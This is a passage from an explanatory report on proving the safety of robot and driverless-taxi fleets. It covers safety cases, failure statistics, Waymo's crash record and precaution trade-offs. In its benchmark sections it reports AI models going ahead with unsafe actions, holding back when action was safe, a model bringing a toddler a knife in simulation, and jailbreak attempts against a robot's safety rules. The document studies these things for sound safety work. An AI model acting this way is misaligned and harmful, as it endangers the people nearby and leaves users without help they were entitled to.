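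Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, extended this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, and that engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe can nearly always find evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe, and to start early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

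Her criticism could apply to the delivery fleet, because the company could fill hundreds of pages with successful disconnection tests without anyone asking what the driving program and the safety controller have in common. SACE reduces this danger by having engineers spend several stages looking for ways the robot could cause harm, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest STPA as one technique for this. But the company that wants to sell the robot still usually writes the safety argument.

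Supporters of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can look for flaws that the authors missed. Hawkins and colleagues say that design reviewers for high-risk systems may need to come from a different organisation. But Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's formally independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had approved work it should have rejected. Reviewers also need enough time, access to the engineers and the power to refuse approval without losing their next contract.

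Engineers can also list in the safety case every reason why a claim might be false, and keep each doubt there until they have evidence against it. A reviewer could then see at once that nobody had checked whether the delivery robots' two programs shared a clock. Engineers may be tempted to list only doubts that are easy to answer, so it makes sense to reward a separate team for finding difficult ones.

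The third reply is that makers can correct a safety case as they learn from robots in use. Under UL 4600, they are expected to choose measurements that would show when a claim is no longer true. The European Commission has tested some possible measurements on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On the best one, which was based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

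Measurements like this can warn of ordinary collisions, because close calls are much more common than crashes, but they give little warning of a dormant fault such as the delivery robots' date error. A fleet operator also needs to watch for small failures that affect many robots at once. If an untested version reaches 60 delivery robots by mistake, the first sub-claim is false even though nobody is hurt, and the company can repair its release system before it sends out a dangerous version.

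## Can testing show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

Testing can show that a robot seldom injures the person beside it, but testing alone can't show that a whole fleet will almost never fail at once. Adding robots gives engineers no more chances to see such a failure. Engineers can get around this limit in several ways, but each depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

### The rule of three

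Suppose a robot has worked for *n* hours without a dangerous failure. If its chance of failing in any one hour is *λ*, its chance of getting through all *n* hours is

(1 − *λ*)ⁿ

When the hourly failure rate *λ* is small, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* hours of testing falls to 5% once *λ* × *n* reaches about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 hours without a failure, for example, the upper limit is one failure per 100 hours.

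*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the robot is below the limit, because that also depends on what engineers knew about the robot beforehand. The rule also assumes that the chance of failure is about the same every hour, that real use resembles the tests, and that somebody notices every failure.

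Aviation limits catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. To show by testing that a robot meets the same limit, engineers would need three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. 10,000 robots running continuously would take 34 years to reach that total, and the design would be obsolete long before then. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, or 54 years.

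Butler and Finelli made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini, who is also one of Zhao's co-authors, in a separate paper that year. Both pairs concluded that some systems need to be so reliable that nobody could run them for long enough to prove that they are.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A thousand cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, could drive that far in 15 months. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or nearly 23 years, because similar rates are much harder to tell apart.

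The first of these targets is now realistic for a large operator. Baidu's taxis had driven about 150 million miles without a driver by mid-2026. But these calculations are about ordinary crashes, in which one car's accident doesn't affect the next car's chances of having one.

### A fleet can count as one machine

If 10,000 robots work non-stop for three years without a dangerous failure, they accumulate 263 million robot-hours. By the rule of three, we can then say with 95% confidence that each robot has a dangerous failure less than once in 88 million hours on average. That rate is well within level e, the strictest level in the machinery standard ISO 13849.

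However, for a fault that affects every robot at once, the fleet counts as one machine with three years of operating experience. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about one catastrophe a year.

Showing that such an event happens less than once a century would take 300 years without one. A larger fleet wouldn't shorten that time, and it would make the catastrophe worse.

Fifty operators could together collect 300 fleet-years in six years. The pooled data would help if their fleets were independent of one another and about equally safe. Otherwise the result would describe the average fleet, and one dangerous fleet among 49 good ones could go unnoticed.

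Software updates make the problem worse. If an operator updates its robots every month, each version has only a month's record, and a month without a catastrophe shows only that the version causes fewer than three a month. To count the record of earlier versions as well, the operator must assume that the new version is no worse than the old one, which ignores much of the danger because a bad update is one of the main ways a whole fleet can fail.

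### Starting from what engineers already know

Engineers who have examined a robot's brakes and safety computer can use Bayesian inference to combine what they already believe about its failure rate with test results. The usual methods need a probability for every possible failure rate, but few people can justify so much detail. If engineers invent it, their answer may be too optimistic.

Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

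In one example, engineers are 90% sure before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the car is only slightly worse than a human, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one. The very safe car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, while the slightly unsafe one has a 47% chance. Driving that distance without a fatality roughly doubles the odds that the car is the very safe one, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which raises the engineers' confidence from 90% to 95%.

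That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. But if the engineers had been only 10% sure at the start, they would have needed 476 million miles.

The same method works for fleets. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a fleet has a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years. The clean time they need for 95% confidence in a weaker claim is:

| Claim about the fleet | Rule of three | With the 90% belief |
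|---|---|---|
| Less than one catastrophe a year | 3 years | 9 months |
| Less than one in 20 years | 60 years | 15 years |
| Less than one in 100 years | 300 years | 75 years |

The reduction is large, but 75 years is still far too long to wait. Most of the confidence comes from the initial 90%, so the engineers have to be able to defend that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in the same way, had no safety faults. Nuclear engineers may have such a record, but makers of humanoids barely have one.

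One fatal accident can undo most of the benefit. With the same 90% belief about the car, engineers would need about 190 million miles without a fatality to show that it has fewer than 4.12 fatal events per billion miles. After a single fatality, they would need 3.9 billion miles. A car as safe as they believed would almost never have had a fatality, so this one is strong evidence against their belief.

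Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much more testing an update needs. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. A little doubt about an update can therefore add millions of miles of testing, which is a good reason for makers to keep the safety controls separate and change them rarely.

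### When a clean record looks suspicious

Tests may also be less informative than they seem because their results are related. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a string of mistakes, so a million miles without a mistake may mean only that the car hasn't yet encountered those conditions.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate that when engineers allow for the possibility that test results are correlated, their confidence in a system rises at first as it passes more tests, but eventually falls. This happens because even a good system should fail occasionally. One that fails once in 100,000 tests has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 in a row. If a system does pass them all, engineers should start to suspect that the tests are too easy or that their equipment is missing failures. In some cases,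 a few failures among many successes justify more confidence than a perfect record.

The exception is a system simple enough to have no faults at all, because a perfect record is just what such a system should produce. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% sure is free of faults. Further clean tests never lower the assessor's confidence, but they can't raise it above a ceiling of roughly

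*θ* / (*θ* + *φ*)

where *θ* is the initial belief that the system has no faults and *φ* is the suspicion that failures cluster. With a *θ* of 70% and a *φ* of 5%, the ceiling is 93%, so no number of clean tests would bring the assessor to 95%. Cutting the suspicion to 2%, perhaps by making the tests more varied, would raise the ceiling to 97%.

This is a strong argument for the small safety channel used in runtime assurance. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that such a channel gives the right command for every input in their model, including untested ones. A proof doesn't depend on the number of hours tested, but it applies to real robots only as far as the model is accurate, and a mistake in the model could affect every robot that uses the channel.

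### Causing failures on purpose

Engineers can deliberately cut the robots' connection to the server, rather than wait for the server to fail, and check that the robots still reach a safe state. This is called fault injection. It splits the question into how often the server fails and how often the robots then fail to reach a safe state.

Suppose a fleet loses its server about once a year. If engineers stage 300 outages and the robots handle every one safely, then by the rule of three, the chance of a dangerous result is below 1% per outage. Dangerous outages should therefore happen less than about once a century. Learning this from ordinary operation would take about 300 years.

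The staged outages have to vary as real ones do, for instance in traffic, weather and battery charge. Repeating one outage 300 times in an empty car park is closer to one test than to 300. The result also applies only to triggers that somebody thought of, so it can't rule out a failure caused by an unforeseen one, such as a date error.

Stranding thousands of taxis on real roads would be dangerous, so engineers would do most of this testing in simulation. Simulated driving is also much faster. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with over 20 million on public roads. But a simulator can reveal only problems it reproduces. If it uses the same outdated map as the cars, the simulated road will match the map and the cars will seem to drive perfectly.

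Near misses provide real-world evidence without anyone dying. To use that evidence, engineers need to know what share of near misses would turn deadly, but for fleets they have little idea. Neither the San Francisco stoppage nor the Wuhan one is known to have killed anyone. If we treat the two as a random sample, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 78% of such stoppages would be deadly.

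Trends in test results can also mislead. Companies that test driverless cars count how often a human driver takes over, and the number usually falls as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues think this trend is useful for planning but does not prove that the car is safe. If most takeovers involve minor problems, fixing those problems would lower the number even if the car still made its rarest and most dangerous mistakes.

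### Can robots recognise danger?

Learned controllers are too complex for most proofs, so researchers test the controllers' judgement with collections of dangerous situations. Google DeepMind's first collection, ASIMOV, appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also tested whether written rules of conduct made AI models safer.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) followed it with ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* ASIMOV-2.0 includes 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. It also includes 287 generated videos of accidents and 164 images that test whether a model stays within a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load.

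The leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in about 92% of the written scenarios but did worse on video, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 40% lower. The best model's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1.5 metres in that time. Every model broke the robot's limits in at least 38.6% of the image cases.

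Newer models do better. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's July 2026 model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, came with the model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and calls for human help when unsure. But the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) bar customers from using the model for safety-critical work, including transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

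*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a broader test with 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of images. In each task, the model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. In the sequences it can also recover from a mistake or call a person. An answer counts as correct only if the model makes the right choice, identifies the danger and proposes a workable next step.

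These are some of the results for the sequences:

| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead when it shouldn't have | Held back when it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 1.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 52.8% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B (Cui and colleagues) | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

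Claude Opus 5.5 also did best on the single images, with 56.1%. Many of the errors were excessive caution, which is annoying but rarely deadly in a household robot, so the overall score is a poor guide to the dangerous errors. GPT-5.5 came second but wrongly went ahead about half as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The small model that Cui and colleagues trained never wrongly went ahead, although nearly three quarters of its answers were wrong in some way.

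A model that answers questions about pictures may behave differently when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday situations in writing and in a simulator. The models nearly always responded safely in writing, but in the simulator they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate does not estimate how often a real robot would do the same.

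*LEASH* (2026) went further, testing models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot arm. To protect the operators, the researchers left GPT-6 Luna out of the physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably. This was sensible, but the physical results therefore exclude the model that worried them most. Each of the other models attempted each task only once in a given set-up. Even 13 harmless runs out of 13 would be compatible with harm in as many as one run in five.

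### Why a good average says little about the worst case

Suppose two makes of household robot each respond safely in 99% of test scenes. One fails at random, while the other fails whenever there is smoke in the room, which happens in 1% of the scenes. If a wildfire fills a town with smoke, every robot of the second make there will fail at the same time. The tests score one decision at a time, so the average is the same for both makes.

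Testing against attacks has the same problem. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% for resisting attempts to talk a robot's AI out of its safety rules. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 attempts. The attacker could then try the same trick on every robot that uses the model.

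The tests are also too small to reveal rare errors. Claude Opus 5.5 never simply went ahead with a harmful request in the EmbodiSafety sequences, but the published percentages imply only 79 such requests. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be nearly 4%.

The official answers are also uncertain. When Cui and colleagues had three more experts label a sample of the sequences, the majority disagreed with the official answer in about 8% of cases. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which people disagreed too much, which makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous situations that a robot will meet in a real home.

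If a robot faces a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours, keeping accidents to one per billion hours means its model can mishandle at most one in a million of those situations. Showing this would take three million varied test scenes without a mistake, while EmbodiSafety contains 1,632 tasks.

A separate safety channel makes the target much easier to meet. If the channel fails to stop the robot once in 10,000 times, the model can be wrong in up to one dangerous situation in 100, and 300 test scenes without a failure would be enough to show that it meets that limit. It therefore makes more sense to test the whole robot than its AI model alone. *ARC* (2026) makes a similar point about ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't certify a complete system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

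The calculation works only if the model and the channel fail independently, so they shouldn't rely on the same sensors.

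## When does more precaution cost more lives than it saves?

Precaution leads to more deaths overall when it delays a robot that would have prevented more deaths than the precaution does. This matters most for driverless cars, because tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year and safer cars can't prevent any of those deaths until they are in use. Delaying a robot that saves no lives may be expensive and inconvenient, but it doesn't lead to more deaths.

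### Six rules for one decision

Suppose an operator of driverless taxis could fit every car with a separate braking computer for a total of $5 million a year. Its engineers estimate that this would cut the annual chance of a fleet failure that kills 300 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. On average, the computers would save 0.27 lives a year (300 × 0.0009). If preventing a death is worth $14 million, close to the value US transport officials use, the benefit is about $3.8 million a year.

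| Rule | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Money and effort should go where they do the most good on average | Leave it out, since it costs more than it is worth |
| As low as reasonably practicable | People who create a risk should reduce it unless the cost is far out of proportion | Fit it |
| Beat a human baseline | A robot that kills fewer people than human drivers is an improvement | Optional if the taxis already beat human drivers |
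| Weak precaution | Lack of proof is a poor excuse for ignoring a serious danger | Fit it if it is cost-effective |
| Strong precaution | Whoever creates a danger should have to prove that it is acceptable | Keep the taxis off the road until the operator can show they are safe |
| Catastrophe-only precaution | Society can recover from small mistakes but perhaps not from the worst ones | Fit it, if 300 deaths counts as a catastrophe |

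The expected-value answer depends on a probability that nobody knows well. If the chance of a disaster without the computer were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the benefit would be about $8 million, and the operator should buy the computer.

"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. Since a court ruling in 1949, employers have had to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Here the cost is only about 1.3 times the benefit. Under guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its probability is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. By that standard, the taxis would need the computer, or something equally good, whatever it cost.

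Koopman and Widen describe being safer than human drivers as the main test that Waymo and its former rival Cruise used when they talked about safety. The test is simple and the public can understand it, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. A failure that kills 0.3 people a year on average hardly changes a large fleet's death rate, so the operator could pass the test without fixing it.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is hard to disagree with, but the declaration does not define what counts as cost-effective.

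### When waiting is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong version in *Laws of Fear* (2005): it forbids every option, because regulation also creates risks. If the operator launches its taxis, a shared fault might kill hundreds of people. If it waits, people will die in crashes that the taxis might have prevented. Nobody can prove that either course is safe, so a rule requiring proof of safety forbids both. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice the new danger and take the familiar one for granted.

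Defenders reply that the precautionary principle must also apply to the precautions it recommends. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution is not justified if the same version of the principle, with the same standard of evidence, would count against it. A long ban on autonomous taxis that are clearly safer than human drivers would fail this test, because the evidence that people die on the roads is much better than the evidence that fleets cause disasters. A requirement to release updates gradually would probably pass.

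This reply removes the contradiction, but it also makes the strong version much less strict. Its supporters have to compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting, which is what Sunstein wanted regulators to do.

Sunstein himself accepts a version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes, especially when nobody can estimate the probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face a realistic threat whose worst outcome is unacceptable.

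Driverless taxis don't meet Gardiner's conditions, because they could save thousands of lives. A humanoid that dances in a shopping centre comes much closer to meeting them, if it could realistically fail in a way that causes mass casualties. So two robots could be equally likely to cause a disaster and still deserve different treatment.

### "The Enemy of Good"

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. It compares putting the cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across 500 possible futures. Its model combines assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become.

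Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives in the long term in every scenario tested, and in the short term in nearly all of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
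| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Almost perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before launch |
| Cars do 80% of American driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting 20 years therefore results in 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. This is far more than the number of lives a 10% improvement could save in the first year, because an early start also brings forward the years when nearly everyone has a much safer car.

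It would take 173 fleet failures with 3,000 deaths each to cancel out the 520,000 lives saved, or one every three and a half months for 50 years. Waiting might not prevent those failures. A car that almost never crashes by itself can still depend on the same server as every other car, so a delay reduces the risk of a fleet failure only if engineers use the time to make such shared systems safer.

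The weakest assumption is that cars need to drive on public roads in large numbers to improve quickly. If makers could learn as much from simulation and supervised testing, waiting to release the cars would lead to far fewer extra deaths. RAND also stresses that the model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

Driverless cars have so far spread much more slowly than in the early-launch example. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that three leading companies have fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the United States, which has 285 million registered vehicles. It also cites a forecast that driverless cars will be only 0.5% of the US light vehicle market by 2035. If cost and demand limit their spread, a few months of extra safety work may delay the benefits very little.

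Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the study. Her conclusion was more cautious than the study's title suggests. She thought the right time to launch was probably when the vehicles were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry.

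### What Waymo's crashes show

RAND had to assume how safe the cars would be, but there is now a substantial driving record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

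The second figure amounts to about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Three is a small number, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even if Waymo's cars would normally have nine such crashes over that distance, they would still have almost 85% fewer than human drivers.

Independent evidence supports this. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

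The IIHS study provides little information about other companies. They have to report crashes but not how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The effect on deaths is also still uncertain. At the national rate RAND used for 2013, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 20% chance of at most one death over that distance. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, told The New Republic that the company would need a billion miles.

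Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructing past crashes can't reveal the kinds of fatal crash that only driverless cars would have.

Waymo's cars may replace professional drivers, so it is reasonable to ask whether their safety should be compared with that of professionals rather than average drivers. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars. The transport writer Andrew Miller says this is wrong, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own figures, which imply only one such crash in about 90 million miles.

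Some driverless taxi passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus, which is much safer than a car. Koopman and Widen point out that driverless taxis could therefore increase total deaths even if they were as safe as human drivers. This matters less if Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes is accurate, because its cars could then drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

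In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman mainly objects to relying on the total number of deaths alone. He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public would reject this, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year. He wants cars to meet several conditions at once, including no large increase in risk for any one group of road users and no unjustified breaking of traffic rules.

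The example is deliberately extreme, and Koopman doesn't expect it to happen. It is a good argument for fixing a dangerous pattern quickly, but a weaker one for going back to human drivers, because that would kill 30,000 other people.

The two sides also disagree about how to apply medical ethics. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who compared Waymo's record to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the opposite argument, that a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse deaths in its trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

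Slotkin's comparison works well for ordinary crashes, which Waymo's cars have had many chances to avoid. A fleet failure is more like a rare side effect that would harm many patients on the same day, and excellent average results are weak evidence that one won't happen.

### How often would a disaster have to happen?

A simple calculation shows how ordinary safety and rare disasters compare. Suppose 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers do a tenth of the driving. They save

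40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400 lives a year

A fleet failure that killed 300 people would cancel this benefit only if it happened at least once every nine months. One that killed 3,000, Consumer Watchdog's estimate for an attack on connected cars, would have to happen at least once every seven and a half years.

Nothing in the record suggests that failures that kill 300 people will happen every nine months. Failures that kill 3,000 are harder to rule out, because large driverless fleets have not existed long enough to show whether one would happen every seven or eight years. If the cars were 80% safer, they would save 3,200 lives a year, and even failures that kill 3,000 would have to happen about every 11 months to cancel the benefit.

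Today's fleets are much smaller, which reduces the benefit. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 150 million miles. Human drivers would have about 1.6 deaths over that distance, so taxis that prevented 80% of them would save about 1.3 lives a year. An attack that killed 43 people, the more pessimistic of the earlier figures for a fleet of this size, would cancel 33 years of benefit. The main reason to hurry now is to reach the larger benefits of bigger fleets sooner.

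These comparisons treat 300 deaths in one disaster as exactly as bad as 300 deaths in separate crashes. Some regulators give disasters more weight. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites, for example, require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times rarer. This is roughly equivalent to weighing a disaster by the square of the number of deaths. The table shows how often a disaster would have to happen to cancel 400 lives saved a year:

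| Weight given to deaths in a disaster | 300 deaths | 3,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The same as other deaths | Every 9 months | Every 7.5 years |
| Ten times as much | Every 7.5 years | Every 75 years |
| The square of the number of deaths | Every 225 years | Every 22,500 years |

There are good reasons to give disasters some extra weight, because they can overwhelm hospitals, devastate a town and make people afraid to travel. But a heavy weighting can lead to many deaths. Suppose a failure that kills 300 people would happen once a century. A regulator who squared the number of deaths in each accident would keep the cars off the road to prevent it, and 40,000 people would die over that century as a result.

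A backlash could lead to more deaths than the disaster. If 300 deaths led the government to ban self-driving cars for five years, another 2,000 people would die whom the cars would have saved. This makes preventing the disaster much more valuable, but it isn't a reason never to launch, because a ban only returns the country to human driving.

Much smaller accidents have already caused a backlash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. Koopman and Widen describe how the taxi braked hard but struck her, lost track of where she was, and then dragged her as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, though the high cost was also a reason.

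If a robot saves no lives, such as a humanoid that folds laundry, even one disaster would increase total deaths. People may still accept a small risk for the convenience, as they do with gas cookers, but makers can't justify a hurried launch by pointing to road deaths. If a humanoid would replace people in a dangerous job, however, such as handling explosives, delaying it leaves those workers at risk.

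### What China, Waymo and Figure chose

After about a hundred of Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the freeze halted expansion and new test projects and that local governments had to strengthen their safety reviews. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose share prices fell. Permits were available again by 23 July, according to San Vicente.

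The freeze probably caused few deaths directly. If it kept 3,000 extra taxis off the road for four months, and they would have been as beneficial as the American taxis in the calculation above, they would have saved less than half a life in that time. The freeze also cost companies money and kept them from gaining experience. Its benefit is harder to judge because the cause of the stoppage is still not public, but halting Baidu's competitors made sense if their cars might have the same weakness.

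China then announced its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Zhang reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that makers must manage safety from design to daily operation. Before deployment, they must test their systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. The rules also require a way to override and deactivate the system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

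Makers have almost 11 months to prepare, so the standard should cause much less delay than an open-ended freeze. An override in each car could help a passenger or a rescue worker, but it would do little when a hundred cars fail at once.

Waymo has chosen a slower engineering route than some competitors, which use a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo tried this approach and decided that it did not meet its safety requirements at its scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo benefits commercially if people believe there is no shortcut, but the decision fits the case for keeping checks outside the learned controller. Its crash record also shows that a company can take such precautions and still prevent injuries.

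Caution can also create risks. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed crashes in which a Waymo might have made a mistake. In all but one, the possible mistake was stopping in a bad place or for too long. Waymo's smallest statistically significant reduction in injury crashes is 48%, for rear-end crashes. Stopping too readily may be part of the reason, and a rule that made cars stop at any uncertainty could cause more of these crashes.

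The conflict between safety and speed in humanoid robotics has reached the courts. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He said he had warned executives that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had gashed a steel refrigerator door while malfunctioning. He also alleged that the company had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

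These are one side's claims, and they concern injuries to one person at a time, not mass casualties. But if they are true, the usual argument for speed, that earlier deployment saves lives, would not apply. If a household robot arrives a year late, people do their own tidying for another year, a much smaller loss than a year of preventable road deaths.

### Which precautions take the most time?

The delay varies enormously from one precaution to another. Some of these figures are only rough estimates:

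| Precaution | Likely delay |
|---|---|
| A different security key for each robot | Almost none |
| Physical end-stops or a separate safety computer | Little during design, but possibly years if added later |
| Releasing an update to a few robots first | Days or weeks for each update |
| Staged loss-of-connection tests | Weeks or months |
| Freezing new permits after a serious failure | About four months in China |
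| Waiting until cars are almost perfect | 20 years in RAND's example |
| Proving by operation alone that one fleet has less than one disaster a century | 300 years |

The precautions in the top half of the table are much more worthwhile than those in the bottom half. Separate keys and safety computers directly reduce the risk of a fleet failure, whereas waiting until cars are almost perfect mainly reduces ordinary crashes, and people keep dying during the wait.

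Even a short delay can lead to deaths when a fleet is large. The cars in the earlier calculation, which do a tenth of American driving, would still have 3,600 deaths a year. If an update would prevent 5% of those deaths, testing it for two weeks before release would lead to about seven deaths that the update could have prevented. The test is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 43 chance of stopping a flaw that would have killed 300 people. Few updates are likely to be that dangerous, so an operator might choose a shorter test or a faster staged release.

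Most updates don't make such a large difference to safety. A redesigned passenger screen doesn't save lives, so the operator can test it for months without causing any deaths. Security fixes are the main exception, because delaying them leaves the cars open to attack.
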